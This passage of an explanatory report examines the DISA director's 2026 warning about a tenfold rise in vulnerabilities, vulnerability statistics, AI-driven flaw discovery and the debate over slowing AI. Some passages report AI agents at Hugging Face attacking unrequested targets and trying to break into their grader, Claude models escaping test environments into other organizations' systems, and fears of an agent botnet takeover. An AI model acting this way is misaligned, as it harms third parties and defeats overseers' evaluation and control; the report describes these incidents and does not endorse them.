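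He had also spoken about the speed of AI earlier in 2026 at TechNet Cyber, a conference in Baltimore. AFCEA's *DISA Director Calls for Industry Partnerships as Frontier AI Reshapes Warfighting* quotes him explaining that after someone discovers a flaw, engineers have to change the code, turn the change into a patch or a new setting, and get it onto every affected part of the DODIN. "We cannot do that," he said of his own team, before telling the companies in the room that they could do it together. The admission was frank, but appeals for help from industry are also normal at industry conferences.

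The September speech therefore contained little new policy. The published accounts of the August speech do not mention the three decades, the "peril", the chains of minor flaws or the factor of ten. These details made the warning easier to quote, and all four appeared in the coverage that followed the Post's article. Raw Story, however, credited the point about chains to an outside expert, Nicholas Leiserson.

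In November, Stanton called AI an "accelerant poured onto everything for which we are responsible", as Harper reported, and again argued for training and standardization. He said he found it "eye-opening" that OpenAI models, during internal testing, had reportedly broken into a data pipeline at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He thought the Pentagon did not need separate protection against such accidents, because the same defenses work whether or not anyone intended the attack.

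### How the story changed

The warning reached a much larger audience on 17 September, when the Post published an article about the Pentagon's aging networks. CBS News had published its article on AI and threats to the US military the day before, and it dealt mainly with the Iran-linked search for Navy targets.

Raw Story, an American news site, published its summary of the Post's article at 6:42 that morning, Washington time. Foreign outlets covered the article the same day, including the Israeli channel i24NEWS, in *30 Years of Neglect* (2026), and Turkey's state news agency, Anadolu Ajansı, which reported the "claim" that the Pentagon's aging digital infrastructure posed a national security risk. In Russia, Mamaev (2026) covered it for the state news site Vesti in *The West Says the Pentagon Put Off Updating Its Computer Networks for Years*. The Moscow radio station Govorit Moskva ran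 a short item, *WP: Pentagon Put Off Updating Outdated Computer Networks for Years* (2026).

These outlets disagreed about what had increased tenfold and about who Stanton was:

| Outlet | What had risen tenfold | Stanton's position |
|---|---|---|
| DefenseScoop, 10 September | Zero-days, with no mention of where | Commander of the Pentagon's cyber defense command and director of DISA |
| MeriTalk, 10 September | No figure | Commander of the Cyber Defense Command and director of DISA |
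| Raw Story | Vulnerabilities across the Pentagon's networks | Leader of the Army's cyber defense command |
| i24NEWS | Vulnerabilities in cybersecurity generally, as a prediction | Commander of the US Army Cyber Defense Command |
| Anadolu Ajansı | Cybersecurity vulnerabilities | Director of DISA and commander of the department's cyber defense |
| Vesti | Vulnerabilities in cybersecurity systems, faced by the Pentagon | Head of the US Army's cyber command |
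| Govorit Moskva | Vulnerabilities in internet security systems, faced by the Pentagon | Head of Cyber Command |

In Lawrence's account, Stanton was talking about zero-days in general. How much a tenfold rise in those would affect the Pentagon depends on which of the faulty products it uses. Raw Story reported a "tenfold" spike across the Pentagon's own networks, which is a claim about thousands of systems. To support that claim, the department would need counts of the flaws in those systems at two dates, and it does not appear to have a complete list of the systems. Stanton's remark that this is what "we're up against" may have contributed to the different reading, because "we" could mean either the department or everyone who defends a network.

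Raw Story also reported that AI had caused the increase in flaws. The AI tools tested in 2026 mostly found mistakes that people had made long before, such as the OpenBSD flaw from 1998. A network can therefore have ten times as many known flaws as it did a year ago even if no one has added new ones. The danger still grows, because more people can find and use the flaws. The department has to repair the old mistakes, since restricting its own use of AI would not remove them.

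i24NEWS changed the tense. It reported that "the Cybersecurity Agency at the Pentagon" had predicted a tenfold increase as AI develops, although Stanton had described something that had already happened. A reader of that version could think the Pentagon still had time to prepare. The article also attributed an estimate about AI's growing ability to find flaws to "the US Army's Cyber Defense Division". Both names look like garbled versions of Stanton's own organizations, so one general's remarks came to look like the findings of two agencies.

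It was the only one of the five outlets summarizing the Post to mention zero-days, and it wrongly described them as intrusions rather than flaws. The five outlets worked from the same article but disagreed, so at least some of the changes must have come after the Post published it.

The claim about maintenance changed too. Stanton said that the department had deferred it. Raw Story wrote that the systems had gone "without major upgrades for nearly 30 years", which is a much stronger claim and, taken literally, false. The regional security stacks were a major upgrade, though an unsuccessful one, and DISA has since been installing Thunderdome. Stanton's wording is consistent with this history, because an organization can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on new equipment while neglecting the equipment it already has.

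Raw Story also reports Stanton as saying that the department had underfunded network maintenance to pay for advanced weapons. This is plausible, and resembles Senator Rounds's complaint that IT is the "bill payer". But neither of the reports from 10 September includes it, and in Lawrence's account Stanton did not specify the reason. He may have given this explanation in a part of the speech that the trade reporters left out. It may also have come from the Post or its experts, since Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations made a similar point in the article. i24NEWS attributed the claim that the department chose weapons over networks to the Post's report, not to Stanton.

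The Post's article also drew on GAO's 2025 review of business systems, which Raw Story slightly overstated. Raw Story wrote that two of the 24 programs had no cybersecurity risk strategy "at all", but GAO found only that they had no *approved* strategy. Raw Story also described four programs without plans for zero trust as having no plans for "stronger defenses", although a program can strengthen its defenses in other ways.

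The mistake about Stanton's job is understandable because he is an Army officer and his command's name is very similar to that of Army Cyber Command. Another Army lieutenant general, Christopher Eubank, leads Army Cyber Command, according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*. Mamaev's version is more ambiguous, because Russian writers often use "the US army" for all of the American armed forces. On that reading he, like Govorit Moskva, gave Stanton the job of General Rudd, who heads US Cyber Command.

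The error could lead readers to think Stanton was warning only about the Army's networks, when he is responsible for defending all of the Pentagon's. The outlets that gave him the wrong command also left out his job at DISA, so their readers could not tell that some of the networks he was criticizing belonged to his own agency, or that he was promoting its program to replace them.

Anadolu Ajansı was the most careful of the five. It gave both of his job titles correctly and attributed the claim of a national security risk to the Post. It also linked the story to the American dispute over slowing AI development, as Raw Story and i24NEWS did.

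The two Russian items were only a few paragraphs long and left out that dispute. Both translated Stanton's "potential peril" remark fairly closely and kept his promise that there would be no more delay. Mamaev ended by recalling a report from three days earlier that chaos in the Pentagon under Pete Hegseth was hindering important security work. This presented the warning about old software to Vesti's readers as another example of disorder in the American military.

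## Whether vulnerabilities have risen tenfold

Some counts of software flaws rose about tenfold in 2026, but the recorded number of zero-days that attackers exploited did not. Whether Stanton was right depends on what he was counting.

The flaw that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD, for example, had existed since 1998, but it could not be counted as *found* until someone noticed it, or as *published* until someone made it public. It would count as an *exploited zero-day* only if an attacker had used it before a fix was available. It remains an *open* flaw on every affected machine that lacks the fix.

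Stanton's figure could refer to flaws that exist, flaws found, flaws published, zero-days exploited, or unfixed flaws on the Pentagon's systems. Nobody can count the flaws that exist, but a tenfold rise is very unlikely because most of the software in use in September 2026 was already in use a year earlier. Companies release partial counts of the flaws they have found. There is good public data on published flaws and some on exploited zero-days. The Pentagon does not appear to publish a count of unfixed flaws on its systems.

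### Published vulnerabilities

Researchers and software makers usually publish a flaw by giving it a number in a public catalog called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Talos, the security research arm of the networking company Cisco, counted 48,196 new entries in 2025, or 132 a day. VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, counted 100,222 for 2026 by 13 November. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that another tally stood at 97,664 the next morning. Both counts were about double the total for all of 2025, with seven weeks of the year left.

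Much of the increase came after Stanton spoke. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, showed 57,883 entries for the first eight months of 2026, a monthly rate 1.8 times the 2025 average. The next 40,000 or so came in about ten weeks, more than four times the 2025 rate. This comparison is rough because it combines different tallies. An earlier forecast, reported in Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026), was far too low.

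Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to people using AI to search for flaws. But some of it comes from changes in how flaws are recorded. More organizations are now allowed to issue CVE numbers, and VulnCheck and the code-hosting site GitHub have been adding old records. Epoch AI, a research group, limited its own analysis to 21 well-known organizations to avoid unreliable entries. It also noted that public counts omit flaws that have been found but not yet disclosed.

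### Flaws found, reported and fixed

Anthropic's Project Glasswing shows in unusual detail the flaws that AI finds before they reach the public catalog. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had recorded 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software, but only 7,349 had reached its public ledger. Of those, 2,073 were duplicates or had been withdrawn. Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to the software's maintainers, had yet to report 193, and listed 217 as fixed, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

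VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) called the result "a staggering failure" and noted that the ledger had gained only 15 fixes since early September. But Anthropic's own dashboard (2026) lists 629 flaws patched out of 5,087 reported. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that this higher number includes every flaw for which the maintainers have released a fix, even if they never answered Anthropic's report. Neither number includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft fixed in their own products.

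By the broader measure, there were 208 new fixes in those two months, not 15. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the dashboard had shown 421 fixes in early September. VulnCheck was still right that repairs were falling behind, because the number of reported flaws without a patch rose from roughly 1,900 to almost 4,500 over the same period.

The number of raw findings is a poor guide to the number of real flaws. In October Anthropic said it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates because it did not have enough people to check them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities, six described minor ones, and nine still needed a decision. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf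 and Cochran, 2026) describes another project, in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of AI findings to 99 checked reports for six programs.

The models also overrate the severity of flaws. Among flaws in the ledger that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way. A company that ran more scans could easily report ten times as many findings without finding ten times as many serious flaws.

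### Exploited zero-days

Google counts a flaw as a zero-day only if attackers exploited it before a patch was publicly available (The Record, *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows*, 2026). Its researchers found 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) saw a trend toward "stabilization" in these numbers. A tenfold rise from the 2025 count would mean about 900 in a year, more than the 884 exploited flaws, zero-days or not, that VulnCheck (2026) added to its catalog in 2025.

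Those counts stop before Mythos Preview, but VulnCheck's data covers the first half of 2026. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, identified 495 flaws that attackers had newly begun to exploit. For 23.4 percent of them, or about 116, exploitation began on or before the day the flaw was published. In 2025 the share was 28.9 percent of 884, or an average of about 128 every six months. These are not exactly zero-days in Google's sense, since a patch can come out before the CVE entry. But this is the nearest available measure for 2026, and it fell slightly while the number of published flaws was rising fast.

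Attackers may also have used zero-days that nobody has noticed. *Myte Byte* (2026), a bulletin from the Pentagon's Cyber Crime Center (DC3), describes a critical flaw in Cisco equipment that links defense contractors' offices, data centers and military installations. Investigators found that a hacking group, probably working for a state, had been exploiting it since 2023. A count of zero-days made that year would have missed it. Stanton could know of many more such cases, but because the public counts are almost flat, a very large number would have to be missing from them for the total to have risen tenfold.

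His claim is much more plausible if "zero-day" also covers flaws that no attacker has used. Ben Asher and colleagues use the word this way, and report that Claude found more than 500 in well-tested open-source programs. By that definition, every new flaw an AI model finds is a zero-day. The number found could have risen tenfold in a year, although nobody appears to keep a full yearly count.

Exploited flaws of all kinds have increased, but less than published ones. In the first half of 2026, published flaws rose 45 percent from the previous six months, while newly exploited ones rose 10 percent. The share of published flaws that were exploited fell from 2.7 percent in late 2023 to 1.4 percent.

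The share was still about 1.4 percent in mid-November, but the total was growing rapidly, so the number of exploited flaws was too. By then, VulnCheck's catalog of exploited flaws had 1,363 entries for 2026. If that figure is comparable with the 495 for the first half, attackers began exploiting new flaws at more than twice the earlier pace after June.

### Counts that did rise tenfold

The closest match to Stanton's figure comes from Microsoft. *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs, 2026) reports that the company issued nearly 1,000 fixes in September 2026, about ten times its normal monthly number. Microsoft releases its main batch on the second Tuesday of each month, which was September 8, two days before the speech. Stanton may have had this in mind, but there is no public evidence that he did.

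Microsoft fixed even more flaws in October, 1,413 by the count in *Microsoft Patches Record 1,413 Vulnerabilities, Including Exploited Windows Zero-Day* (Kovacs, 2026). It credited language models with finding so many. In all of 2020, its previous record year, it had fixed 1,261. Only one of the October flaws was a zero-day in Google's sense.

Other suppliers had steep increases earlier in the year. *The First CVE Wave* (Garrity, 2026) reports that by mid-May, the number of published flaws in Google's Chrome browser was up 563 percent and CVE entries issued by GitHub were up 476 percent. An increase of 563 percent means 6.6 times as many, so even Chrome was short of a tenfold rise.

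| What people counted | Periods compared | Later count divided by earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited zero-days (Google's definition) | 2024 and 2025 | 1.2 |
| Known exploited flaws | All of 2025, and 2026 to mid-November | 1.5 |
| Published flaws, all products | All of 2025, and 2026 to mid-November | 2.1 |
| CVE entries issued by GitHub | January to mid-May, 2025 and 2026 | 5.8 |
| Published flaws in Chrome | January to mid-May, 2025 and 2026 | 6.6 |
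| Microsoft's monthly fixes | A normal month and September 2026 | About 10 |
| Microsoft's monthly fixes | A normal month and October 2026 | About 14 |

The rises in the table are largest for individual suppliers. The jump in Firefox fixes after Mozilla tried Mythos Preview is also consistent with a tenfold increase. A reader could easily mistake one of these examples for a general trend.

No official Pentagon count supporting the figure has come to light. DC3's bulletin belongs to a program that collects reports of flaws at defense contractors, so it does not cover the department's own networks. If Stanton meant exploited zero-days, the public evidence is against him. If he meant that defenders suddenly had about ten times as many flaws to fix in some important products, he was right about Microsoft, whose software the Pentagon uses heavily. No public data supports Raw Story's version, a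 tenfold rise across the Pentagon's networks.

### What a tenfold rise would do to a backlog

The number of open flaws on a network depends on both how many arrive and how quickly people fix them. As long as repairs keep up with arrivals, the average number of open flaws equals the number arriving each month multiplied by the average number of months each stays open. Mathematicians call this Little's law.

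If 100 new flaws a month affected the supply depot's machines and its technicians took an average of two months to fix each one, the depot would have about 200 open flaws at any time. If 1,000 arrived each month and repairs still took two months, it would have about 2,000. To get back to 200, the technicians would have to cut the average repair time to about six days.

Chains make this worse, because the 39,800 possible sequences of two among 200 flaws become almost 4 million among 2,000.

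Even the two-month average assumes that the technicians can complete 1,000 repairs a month. If they can complete only 120, they could handle 100 new flaws a month with a little time to spare, but with 1,000 new flaws a month the backlog would grow by 880 a month, or more than 10,000 in a year. Working through the list in order would then help little, because most flaws would wait longer every month.

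The example exaggerates the installation work. Ten times as many flaws wouldn't require ten times as many installations, because Microsoft combines many fixes in a single update. But testing may take longer, because a larger update changes more of the system and is more likely to break the depot's ordering program.

The technicians could also choose what to fix first. If attackers exploit about 1.4 percent of flaws, only 14 of the 1,000 would be urgent, well within the team's capacity. But nobody knows in advance which 14. In June 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gave federal agencies four questions for setting priorities: whether the machine is reachable from the internet, whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw, whether they could fully automate the attack, and how much control they would gain. Agencies must fix the worst cases within three days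 and check for intruders.

CISA's directives do not apply to national security systems or certain other Pentagon systems, but the depot could use the same questions. As with severity ratings, a team could still miss a chain of flaws, because it would normally ask the questions about one flaw at a time.

Attackers are also exploiting flaws faster. In VulnCheck's data, the median time between a flaw's publication and its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Carrier Management (2026), an insurance trade publication, quotes Alexander Leslie of the security firm Recorded Future as saying that the average time to exploit a flaw fell from 72 hours to 24. The two sets of figures are too far apart to be measuring the same thing, but both show a decline. Attackers exploited about 200 of the flaws published in the first half of 2026 within 31 days, before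 a depot that takes two months to patch would have fixed them.

Stanton has not given an average repair time for flaws in the DODIN. If the department published that figure and the number of new flaws each month, outsiders could estimate its backlog by multiplying the two.

### Whether finding more flaws is good news

*Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), from APNIC, the body that allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, argues that more published vulnerabilities do not necessarily mean more risk. Many open-source projects are getting serious scrutiny for the first time, and their maintainers can now repair old flaws that an attacker might otherwise have found first.

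Garrity's data partly supports this view. Attackers had exploited 14 (1.3 percent) of the 1,061 published flaws that he could attribute to AI-assisted searches, about the same share as for flaws in general. By November they had exploited 2 of the 442 credited to Anthropic. He concluded that finding flaws with AI gives defenders a chance to fix them before attackers use them, and that the danger so far was "real but modest".

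However, his sample includes only flaws that people chose to report. A criminal or spy who finds a flaw with AI has no reason to apply for a CVE number, and if someone else later reports it, the entry will not show that the attacker used AI. The 1.3 percent figure is good evidence about the flaws that defenders find, but weak evidence about those that attackers find and keep secret.

The Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit that publishes security standards, is more worried about the pace of repairs. Its paper *Security Stagflation* argues that new flaws are arriving faster than people can check, rank and fix them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology runs the main US vulnerability database and adds details that help security teams judge each flaw. The paper points out that since 15 April 2026, the institute has given priority to flaws that attackers are known to exploit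 and to software that the federal government uses. Teams with other software may have to work out more of those details themselves.

This is a serious problem for anyone who patches slowly, because publishing a flaw also tells attackers about it. Suppose two depots run the same program, and a researcher finds an old flaw in it. The maker releases a patch, which attackers study to work out what the flaw is. The first depot installs the patch within a week and is safer than before. The second can't install it because the patch would break its ordering program, so it still has the flaw, and many more people now know how to exploit it.

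Finding vulnerabilities is therefore likely to help the owners of well-maintained systems and harm the owners of neglected ones, at least until they replace those neglected systems. The Pentagon probably has both kinds of system, and outsiders can't tell which effect is larger without knowing how long its repairs take.

Because of the flood of reports, attackers can also now learn about some minor flaws in curl, which many other products contain, before a fix exists. Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, so that more people can help assess and repair them. More than 90 percent of the reports it received in recent years were below high severity. An organization that updates promptly will be exposed until curl's volunteers finish the repair, but one that routinely puts off minor updates could be exposed for years.

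## The September dispute over slowing AI

Washington had been arguing for a week about whether companies should slow AI development when the Post published its article on 17 September. News summaries of the article conflated the two subjects. i24NEWS wrote that executives and lawmakers had expressed "similar concerns" to Stanton's, but the executives were mainly afraid of losing control of future AI models, while Stanton was worried about old software on military networks.

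### Comments on the Pentagon's weakness

Michael Horowitz, who runs the Council on Foreign Relations' program on defense and national security, was one of two outside experts who discussed the Pentagon's networks in the Post's article. He called modernizing them "a pretty urgent priority", according to Raw Story, and warned that adversaries could use the networks' weaknesses to steal military data and disrupt American defenses. He also said the department had long treated network security as an afterthought and diverted money to more prominent projects, a complaint similar to Senator Rounds's.

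Nicholas Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a research group, said that only elite hackers used to be able to combine minor flaws into a major break-in, but with AI tools "you don't need to be a math genius". His claim concerns who can attack rather than how badly the Pentagon has maintained its networks. The undergraduates in Hunan who used AI agents to look for zero-days support his claim, although students who can build such a system are hardly beginners.

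Neither man mentions Stanton in these quotations, so they may have been answering a reporter's questions about the networks rather than responding to the speech. Their support is still useful because, unlike Stanton, they were not promoting their own rebuilding program. But they offered only expert opinion, with no figures measuring the problem.

Stanton does not appear to have taken a side on how fast AI should develop. He had made much of his argument in August, before the dispute began. In November he still treated rapid change as a fact to prepare for. Harper quoted him as saying that without a standard design, "we won't be able to drive at the speed required".

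### The calls to slow down

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation on X a day or two before Stanton's speech. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The post had more than 115 million views by the evening of 9 September, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. Raw Story and Anadolu Ajansı later changed the timeframe to within ten years, which could mean as late as 2036.

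Coxon had worked at Anthropic for four months and left two months before he would have received any shares, so he no longer stood to gain from a rise in the company's value. He still owned a stake in OpenAI, his previous employer. He told Mills he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, but he feared that competition would lead it to do so: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also thought that "excessive paranoia of China" sometimes helped people justify going ahead.

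Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making models behave as their developers intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

On 12 September, two days after Stanton spoke, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), a long essay calling on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI. He was also alarmed by the incident at Hugging Face, in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the system that was grading them. Stanton called the same incident "eye-opening" in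 November.

Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Neither of his reasons was about neglected military software, though poorly maintained machines would presumably be easier to hijack.

He proposed three steps:

- Each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of continuing access that employees have, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
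- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to "unchecked" progress. Amodei noted that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult and would need government support.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking whether they complied.

The only firm promise concerned the evaluators, who do not by themselves slow anything down. Amodei also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe and to let outsiders confirm that they were safe.

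Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on X the same day: "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier". Elon Musk, of xAI, wrote "Dario is right", according to Brewster (2026), in *'Dario is right'*. i24NEWS described the three men as supporting "a joint agreement" to slow down, but their statements endorsed the idea without setting a speed, date or penalty. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest AI companies had all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that Saturday.

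A coordinated slowdown faced obstacles from the start, including competition at home and abroad, the desire for profit, and opposition from President Trump. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, noted that any of the companies could in theory have slowed down alone, but that the companies' proposals relied on cooperation and, to some extent, regulation.

### Trump, Vance and the race with China

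On 14 September Trump called himself "the Hoax Buster" on his social network, Truth Social, and said it was a hoax that AI would "take over, consume, and destroy the World" (*'I am the hoax buster'*, RTL Today, 2026). He compared the fear to warnings about climate change, which he also dismisses. He asked why the heads of AI companies would ever want regulation (*"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*, Stan, 2026). A week later he repeated that robots would not attack people any time soon and promised to speed up AI (*Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas*, Raw Story, 2026).

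Trump was rejecting predictions that AI would conquer the world, not Stanton's warning. The Post had not yet reported that warning when he first used the word "hoax". Someone could agree with Trump about those predictions and still want the Pentagon to install its patches.

Anadolu Ajansı reported that Trump and Vice President JD Vance considered the companies' appeals insincere and wanted AI work to continue at full speed so that the United States would not fall behind China. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that on 29 September Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The Pentagon's top AI officer took a similar view of the calls for a slowdown, saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach" (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users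 in one week*).

The evidence about the companies' sincerity is mixed. OpenAI said it would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", which could be costly. Yet by the end of the month it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, and had announced products meant to let AI act more independently. A company can propose something sensible for selfish reasons, so its motives are not evidence of whether a slowdown would work.

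### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies' signatories were Amodei, Musk, the chief executives of Google, Meta and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The same day Trump ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

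*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of controls. Each company should monitor what its models can do and how they behave, including any cybersecurity risks. An internal team should check that this monitoring works and that the problems it finds are fixed. An independent outside auditor should also test the controls, and a committee of independent board members should oversee all of it.

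The companies also agreed to stop their models from unintentionally breaking into other systems. Anthropic had already reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organizations' systems without authorization. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements, although the signatories accepted that laws might eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

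None of the four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models, so the accord did not give the slowdown's supporters what they had asked for. It also does little to protect the DODIN. If the controls work, an American company's model is less likely to break into a military network by accident, but they would not stop a spy who runs a downloaded model on a private computer or help anyone replace an old operating system.

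In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlining a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also set "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pace the most advanced development. By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators.

### What each argument means for old networks

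One argument for slowing AI is that software flaws are found faster than they are fixed. Software makers have fixed only a small share of the flaws that Anthropic has reported to them, and better models will probably find more. If AI improved more slowly for a year or two, the makers could write the missing patches and the Pentagon could install them before attackers had much better tools.

Amodei did not make this argument about the Pentagon. He wanted the extra time mainly for alignment research and public debate. But he also said progress should be slow enough for "risk prevention" to keep up, and he counted cyberattacks among the risks. It is therefore reasonable to extend his proposal to old military networks.

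Those who want full speed can point to Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to defenders first. It could do this because it had the model before potential attackers did. If a Chinese company built the next such model, China's government could give it to its own hackers, and American defenders might learn of it only after a break-in. An American slowdown could make that more likely.

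The argument for repairing the networks first rests not on forecasts but on existing models, which can find a flaw from 1998 or turn a new patch into an exploit within an hour. The danger would therefore remain if all AI development stopped today. According to Anadolu Ajansı, the Post reported that cybersecurity experts considered the Pentagon's vulnerability more pressing than Washington's debate about human extinction. Repairs would be useful however fast AI develops, but they will take a long time, as the experts in i24NEWS' account warned. How capable attackers become in the meantime depends partly on the pace of AI development.

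### Whether a slowdown would bind adversaries

Slowing AI development would not remove the models people have already downloaded. Downloadable models might also keep improving, because their developers could still catch up with what the leading companies had already built. In AISI's tests on a simulated company network, open-weight models were about seven months behind the leading models. If that gap applied generally and the leading companies had stopped development completely in September 2026, the free models available to attackers would still have improved until about April 2027.

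The same figure gives a rough idea of how long the leaders could slow down before losing their lead. If they worked at half speed while everyone else continued at full speed, the others would gain half a month every month, and a seven-month lead would disappear in 14 months. The true lead could be longer for models as strong as Mythos Preview.

Developers behind the leaders can make progress through *distillation*, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. This can transfer some of the better model's abilities without access to its internal workings. Elbaum (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* that adversaries can copy the publicly released models the Pentagon relies on without breaching its systems. If he is right, racing ahead gives the United States less of an advantage than it seems to, because each release also helps its rivals. A slowdown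 by the leaders would also partly slow developers who depend on copying, because they would have less to copy.

Anthropic has acknowledged that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider debate that was missing. Downes (2026) quotes this remark in a commentary also called *We Must Pace the Frontier* and doubts that Amodei's measures would deal with the danger he describes.

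A slowdown by democratic countries alone would have the same weakness on a larger scale. Amodei proposes seeking an agreement with China while continuing to restrict exports to it. He welcomed a hotline that the White House had arranged with China in September for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could help the two governments manage an accident, but it would not limit what either country builds.

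Amodei and Trump are closer on China than the September headlines suggested. In November, Amodei called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not "build AI first". He and Trump both want the United States to stay ahead, but they disagree about whether it can safely give up some of its lead to be more cautious. The "unilateral disarmament" objection is therefore strong against a pause by American companies alone, but weaker against a modest slowdown that preserves most of the lead.

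### Whether the Pentagon would use the extra time

The department's record gives little reason to think that more time alone would lead to more repairs. It had decades to fix its systems before AI could write exploits, and it knew about many of the flaws, yet one weapons office fixed only 1 of 20 known flaws. Repairs were held up for lack of money, testing and permission, which a slowdown in AI would not provide.

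Slowing AI could reduce the pressure to upgrade aging networks. Stanton gave AI as his reason for saying "No more" to deferred maintenance, so a commander who thought the threat had receded might postpone an upgrade again. This is speculation, but it fits how commanders have treated risks that did not appear in a budget.

However, the department came much closer to its goal for retiring old business systems in fiscal 2024 than it had the year before, so it can speed up some of this work. Extra time may also matter for its zero-trust work. Counting from his September essay, Amodei's 6 to 12 months would end between March and September 2027. Most of the department's zero-trust targets are due on 30 September 2027, just after that period.

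If a slowdown added the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for, the danger he described would arrive between March 2028 and September 2029. That would be at least five months after the department's 2027 targets, but still before its deadlines for operational technology (2030) and weapons (2035). This comparison assumes that the department meets its deadlines, and Amodei's dates reflect his worry rather than a measured trend.

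Software makers may need even longer. In September and October, they fixed about 104 a month of the flaws Anthropic had reported. At that rate, clearing the backlog of almost 4,500 would take about three and a half years, even if nobody reported another flaw. More money or better tools could speed up the work. Without them, a pause of a year or two would leave many of the flaws open, and the Pentagon would still have to install the patches it received.

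New reports of flaws would also continue during a slowdown, because people could keep running today's models on code that nobody has searched yet. If the supply depot can repair 120 flaws a month and 1,000 arrive, halving the arrivals would still leave its backlog growing by 380 a month, so the depot would also need to repair flaws faster.

### Whether a lead helps defense more than attack

So far, defenders have probably gained more than attackers from the most advanced restricted models. Mythos Preview helped Mozilla repair many flaws in Firefox, while Anthropic found no attackers using the model in the period it studied. Anthropic is not neutral, though, and it can only report the misuse it detects. The accidents at several companies also show that a model can be dangerous before any attacker obtains it. Still, the documented attackers mostly used weaker models, as one would expect if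 restricting the strongest ones had given defenders some time.

This head start helps defenders only if they can fix flaws before it runs out. Suppose an American company's model finds a serious flaw seven months before anyone could find it with a downloadable model, and the software's maker takes three months to release a patch. A supply depot that installs the patch in two months finishes with two months to spare, but a weapons office that needs five months to test it finishes a month too late.

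Even the depot may be less safe than this suggests. If attackers can work out the flaw from the patch, the depot is exposed for most of the two months it needs to install the patch. Only an organization that installs patches within days would get nearly the full benefit of the lead.

AI could shorten these delays too. Amodei argued in November that the same systems, "pointed in the right direction", would be among the best defenses against carelessly built or misused AI. The tests in which AI agents protected practice networks partly support his claim. But faster progress does not guarantee faster repairs at the depot, because staff there would still have to test an AI-written patch and might need permission to install it.

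## The plan to standardize and repair the networks

The Pentagon's main plan for repairing its networks faster is to standardize them. Dozens of organizations have built their own networks over the years, and DISA is replacing many of these with a few standard ones that it runs itself. The plan does not depend on AI and predates Stanton's warning. The latest figures, from the summer of 2026, show that DISA had moved only a small share of the users the plan covers.

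### The new networks

*DoDNet* is the standard network for ordinary office computing. DISA built it first for the "Fourth Estate", the Pentagon's name for its agencies outside the armed services, such as those that audit contracts and pay the troops. In 2022 DISA hired Leidos, a large government contractor, to move these agencies to DoDNet under a ten-year contract worth up to $11.5 billion.

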